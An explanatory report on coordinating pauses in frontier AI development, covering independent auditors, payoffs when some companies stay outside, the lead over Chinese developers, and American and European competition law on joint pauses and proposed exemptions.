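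METR is the obvious candidate for a mutual auditor, since it has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But Anthropic's contract separates the six METR staff embedded there from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it would also stop the team from warning METR's team at OpenAI. A pausing scheme would need an exception that let one team tell the other only that a model had failed a named test.

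Independence also costs money. Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. But 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its embedded evaluations, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Few nonprofits could afford to do this at every frontier developer for years, because reviewing even part of one risk report takes a lot of work. For an earlier review of Anthropic's biological and chemical risks, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including financially.

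### Companies outside the scheme

Alaga and Schuett warn that even one developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm. An outsider also makes pausing less attractive for everyone else. Suppose the original example includes a third company that stays outside the agreement, and each company that pauses loses 10 to each one that continues. If all three continue, each faces a 15% risk of disaster and an expected loss of 15. If A and B pause, they each lose 10 to the outsider and 5 from the risk it creates, or 15 in total. A and B therefore gain nothing by pausing, although the public still benefits because the risk falls from 15% to 5%.

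With two outsiders and two members, each member ends up with −30 if the members pause and −20 if they continue. Pausing would be better for them only if they thought the disaster would be much worse or could reduce what the outsiders gain.

Companies outside the agreement gain less from a pause if they are far behind. A company that trails by six months can't take many customers during a two-month pause, so it is much more important to include the companies near the front than to include every company. In late 2026 this would mean at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's AI company should also take part, because they are close enough to gain from a pause and because the leaders would worry about them.

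Members can also put pressure on companies that stay out of the agreement. Alaga and Schuett expect a developer that runs no evaluations to still face public pressure once people know that others found a dangerous capability and stopped. Large customers could add to that pressure by buying only from members, and cloud providers could ask anyone who rents enough chips for a frontier training run to accept the same checks. Both measures would raise questions under competition law if rivals organised them together.

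### China

Chinese developers are the outsiders that people worry about most. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The gap depends on the test and on how much stronger the American labs' unreleased models are than their public ones.

Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind American ones. If every American company stopped completely while Chinese companies kept improving at the usual American pace, a two-month pause would reduce the gap to four months, and a six-month pause would close it. If Chinese companies improved at three quarters of that pace, closing the gap would take an eight-month pause. Alaga and Schuett's view that pauses would be too short for China to catch up therefore still looks right for a single pause of a month or two, but doubtful for a scheme that paused everyone three times a year.

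Slower progress can also use up the lead. At half speed, American companies would lose a six-month lead in a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But gaining one extra year takes two years at half speed, and Chinese companies would catch up after the first if nothing slowed them down. A slowdown of that length needs Chinese cooperation or some way to hold Chinese developers back, whereas a short pause over one capability needs neither.

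The calculation probably overstates how fast Chinese companies would catch up during a pause. They learn partly from American models, including by training on those models' outputs, and a pause would give them fewer new models to learn from. Stolen weights, however, could close the gap in a day, so security may do more to protect an American lead than refusing to pause.

A pause also doesn't make a Chinese developer reach the dangerous capability any sooner. If the developer is six months away, it will get there in about six months whether or not American companies pause. The pause gives defenders part of that time to prepare, but the American companies give up some of the progress they would otherwise have made beyond that capability. People who object that a pause helps China are mostly talking about this lost progress. The loss is real, but smaller than it sounds if the pause is short.

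Amodei acknowledges in his plan that an agreement with authoritarian governments would be hard to verify. Most checks that work inside an American company would not work between the United States and China. China is very unlikely to give METR staff employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory, and the US government would not welcome Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. Whistleblowers in China would also take far greater risks than those in California.

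Institutes can already test released models from other countries. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American or British institute can run any evaluation without asking permission, and Chinese institutes can buy access to American products. But these tests don't cover models that companies are still training.

Large training runs are the most promising subject for an agreement because they need so much equipment. The 50,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would draw about 75 megawatts if each used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as 60,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings, power lines and cooling systems on that scale, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The two governments would therefore also have to count chips and allow some inspection of how they are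 used, perhaps by people from a third country.

Neither government could use these methods to find a small training run or check how a laboratory uses a model internally. A first agreement with China would therefore have to cover less than an agreement among American companies. Both sides could promise not to start training runs above a certain size for a fixed period, and either could resume if it had good evidence that the other had broken the promise.

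## Designing coordination that competition law allows

American developers would need their lawyers' approval before agreeing to a coordinated pause, and under current law many lawyers would advise against it. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is based on the assumption that customers do better when rival companies decide separately what to make and when to sell it, but in a coordinated pause rivals would decide this together.

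### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

For most agreements, a court applies the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once someone proves that such an agreement exists, the companies lose, whatever their reasons for making it. For example, a court would weigh the effects if three bakeries shared a delivery van, but not if they agreed to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each, even if they did it to improve the town's health.

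A pause looks a lot like the agreement about the loaves, because each developer promises not to make or sell something that customers want. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright because they are so likely to harm competition. Felstead notes that the case also gives developers some hope. It concerned limits on televised college football, and the Court weighed their effects because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules. Courts may also hesitate to automatically condemn an unfamiliar kind of arrangement. But the NCAA still lost, so a developer could persuade a court to weigh the effects of a pause and still lose.

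The Justice Department and the FTC can bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win collect three times their loss. For example, a court might find that a three-month pause made a product worth 10% less than it would otherwise have been. If 20 million subscribers were paying $20 a month for it, they would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. The leading developers could afford that, and their lawyers probably worry more about years of litigation and the small chance of criminal charges.

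### What European law forbids

The leading American developers also sell in Europe, where an American exemption wouldn't protect them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. One of its examples is an agreement to limit "technical development", which closely fits a training pause. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. The European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

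A restriction "by object" is roughly the European counterpart of a per se violation. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice put an Irish beef industry plan to reduce excess capacity in this category. Unlike American law, however, Article 101 allows even this kind of agreement if the companies can prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
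- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable.
- The agreement doesn't let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Wider public benefits can help meet these conditions. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission let washing machine makers jointly stop selling their least efficient models, and it counted the benefit to the environment as well as customers' savings on electricity. This is probably the closest European precedent for a pause, since companies agreed to take a product off the market partly because it harmed other people. But in 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to power companies' joint plan to close five old coal plants. It calculated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth.

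Developers could make a good argument that a pause benefits consumers, because AI subscribers would be among the victims of an engineered pandemic. They would find it harder to show that the pause was indispensable if better filters might have been enough, or that competition survived when every leading company had stopped. A short pause on models that fail a particular test, with other products still on sale, has a much better chance of being allowed than a general slowdown.

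Felstead suggests exploring the Commission's standing exemption for joint research. But the exemption is for companies that develop something together, and an agreement that limits output generally loses its protection.

### How the risk depends on the scheme

Felstead applies American law to the four versions of the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe. If each developer decides separately to pause, the legal risk is low because the developers have made no agreement. This is true even if a company pauses because a rival's test result alarmed it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own to support a claim that they conspired.

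At the other extreme, a court could well treat a contract among rivals as an illegal limit on output without hearing the safety argument.

Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and applies fixed tests that leave it no discretion. But one company's failed evaluation would still stop another company's product. Separate contracts may also protect developers less than they expect. Toys "R" Us made separate arrangements with toy makers to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs, and the makers accepted, understanding that their rivals would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. Developers that signed with an auditor only because their competitors were signing might be found to have done the same.

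A legal duty to pause removes the problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone.

Felstead's most important point is that the terms that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. Developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, checks and penalties. A penalty clause records who promised what and the penalty for breaking the promise, which a plaintiff might otherwise spend years trying to establish. If developers left these terms vague, they would have little reason to trust one another to stop.

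Developers can avoid some of this risk if each one that receives a warning reruns the evaluation on its own models and pauses only those that fail. Each company's pause then depends on its own result, which addresses Felstead's objection to the auditor version. The developers would still need a common promise to run the test and act on the result, but that looks more like a shared safety standard, which courts usually weigh under the rule of reason.

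### Whether safety is a defence

Even if a court weighs the effects of a pause, it may not count safety as a benefit. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped engineers from competing on price, and the society defended the rule by arguing that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a court couldn't accept the argument that competition was too dangerous in one profession.

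This is awkward for developers because the usual argument for a coordinated pause, that competition pushes companies to release models before they are safe, is much like the engineers' argument that competition would make buildings unsafe.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. The second reason is weaker, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The scale of the harm and the narrowness of the restriction are better distinctions. The engineers' ban applied to simple and complicated projects alike, whereas a pause would apply only to models that failed a test and would end once developers had dealt with the danger.

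Developers could also defend a pause as good for competition. Customers can't tell whether a model is safe, so a shared test gives them information and encourages companies to compete on safety. A judge would probably be more receptive to this argument than to the claim that competition itself is the problem, but it supports a standard for releasing models much better than a ban on training them.

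Experts disagree about how much safety cooperation existing law allows. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November whether such cooperation needed special protection. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that the engineers' case arguably forbids weighing safety against competition, and that agencies have no expertise in doing so.

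A panellist also warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. For example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and they lost in the Supreme Court in 1988. A pausing scheme in which developers vote on whether a rival may resume would be open to the same abuse.

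Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, but ProMarket warns that an alliance of technology companies could violate Section 1 by sharing sensitive information and best practices. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends heavily on which safety work the companies do and what they tell one another.

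### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, before the companies had made any formal agreement, four subscribers to AI products filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down. That day, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as evidence that coordination began earlier.

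They object to collective restraint, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

From this description, the case looks hard to win, because several executives saying they like an idea is far from a deal with dates and limits. But the suit shows why a cautious lawyer might object even to a supportive post on social media. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, from June, would be more useful evidence, because in it the company specified when it would stop.

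### Ways to reduce the risk

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it offers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on collaboration | Justice Department and FTC | Explains when they would weigh a pause instead of condemning it | Customers and states can still sue, and new officials can withdraw it |
| Advance review of a plan | Developers ask, and the Justice Department answers | Reveals whether the department currently intends to sue | The same, and the answer often takes months |
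| Narrow exemption | Congress | Can protect a qualifying pause from private lawsuits too | Developers must show that they qualify, and European law still applies |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Replaces the agreement with an obligation | Someone has to write the thresholds into law and enforce them |

From 2000 to December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would presume lawful, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market. Research collaborations qualified if at least three independent rival efforts remained. A pausing scheme could hardly qualify, because it works best when every leading developer joins. The agencies would have to write guidance specifically for AI safety.

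By May 2026, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks them to restore an older safety zone for sharing information and to give more protection to data that companies have combined, made anonymous or held back for long enough. This would help with routine safety statistics, but a warning about a dangerous model would be useless after a six-month delay. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, suggests applying the rule of reason to safety testing and standards, with safe harbours where appropriate. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The companies tested only public models, which may be a sign that uncertainty about the law discourages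 deeper work.

In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the antitrust agencies as still updating the guidelines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written that summer, notes that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. In mid-November, several of the Chamber's panellists were still asking for such guidance.

The politics of antitrust relief are discouraging. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion, but he is one of the people who would have to approve any new guidance.

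**Advance review.** Developers can already send the Justice Department a specific plan and ask for a "business review letter". The department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them more uncertain than before. Even a favourable letter states only the department's current intentions.

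A developer that has just found a dangerous capability can't wait months for a letter from an antitrust agency, so developers would have to submit the scheme's rules before any model failed. Those rules would include the test, the longest possible pause and the conditions for resuming. Submitting them early is probably the most useful thing developers could do without new legislation, because they would get an answer about specific clauses instead of arguing about antitrust in general.

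**Exemptions.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act comes close to what developers need. Under it, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. Joint safety tests would probably qualify if the companies had a contract. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so a pause probably wouldn't qualify. Felstead proposes an exception for temporary pauses with narrowly defined safety triggers.

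Cybersecurity offers another precedent. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, so in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for sharing this information and helping one another respond. The exemption is a good model for warnings about dangerous capabilities, but it supports a pause less well, because a company that reports an attack doesn't have to withdraw its product.

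Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would go further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act covers risks such as help with biological weapons, offensive cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, and it would explicitly protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the danger worse.

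They would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. This requirement protects the public against sham pauses, but a market leader that also benefits from delaying its rivals could find it hard to meet. Just Security's article strongly supports the bill, but it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September the idea had powerful opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection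 to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked for much less, a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, which might let rivals discuss a pause without protecting the pause itself. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to blanket immunity than to a bill that requires companies to notify the government and prove the purpose of their coordination.

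Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the President's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. AI developers could use it without a new law, but they would need the approval of a president who opposes slowing AI down.

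Felstead calls legislation that creates a legal duty the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A request from officials isn't a substitute for legislation. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that government officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices. If the National Security Agency asked three developers to stop cryptography research, each could safely decide on its own to comply, but agreeing with each other to comply would be riskier.

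### What developers can do now

This ranking follows Felstead's analysis where it applies and is otherwise a judgement from the cases above. It concerns American law.

| Legal risk | Action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Pause alone, without seeking a promise from rivals | There is no agreement |
| Low | Publish a failed evaluation, or ask the government to require a pause | The company acts openly, and the law generally protects lobbying |
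| Low | Share jailbreaks, test methods and incident reports | Rivals learn little about prices or future products |
| Moderate | Privately warn rivals about an unreleased model | The warning may reveal how advanced the model is and when it was due |
| Moderate | Test one another's unreleased models | Lawfare notes the greater uncertainty about this kind of access |
| Moderate | Sign separate contracts with one auditor, and pause only one's own models that fail | Each pause depends on the company's own result, but the contracts may still imply a common agreement |
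| High | Sign the same contracts, but pause when a rival's model fails | One company's result limits another's output, though this is easier to defend than a direct contract |
| High | Agree directly with rivals to stop, or on when to release or resume | This is very close to a classic limit on output |
| High | Agree with rivals not to deal with companies outside the scheme | A court may treat this as a boycott |

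Developers can also lower the legal risk by sending private warnings anonymously through an auditor and leaving out commercial details. They should record their safety reason at the time, because a reason first given after a lawsuit is much less convincing.

In practice, companies are more cautious than the table suggests they need to be. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three rivals were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. But the Forum's director later testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter the copying. If companies can't discuss how to protect their own products, their lawyers are unlikely to approve discussions about when to stop selling those products.
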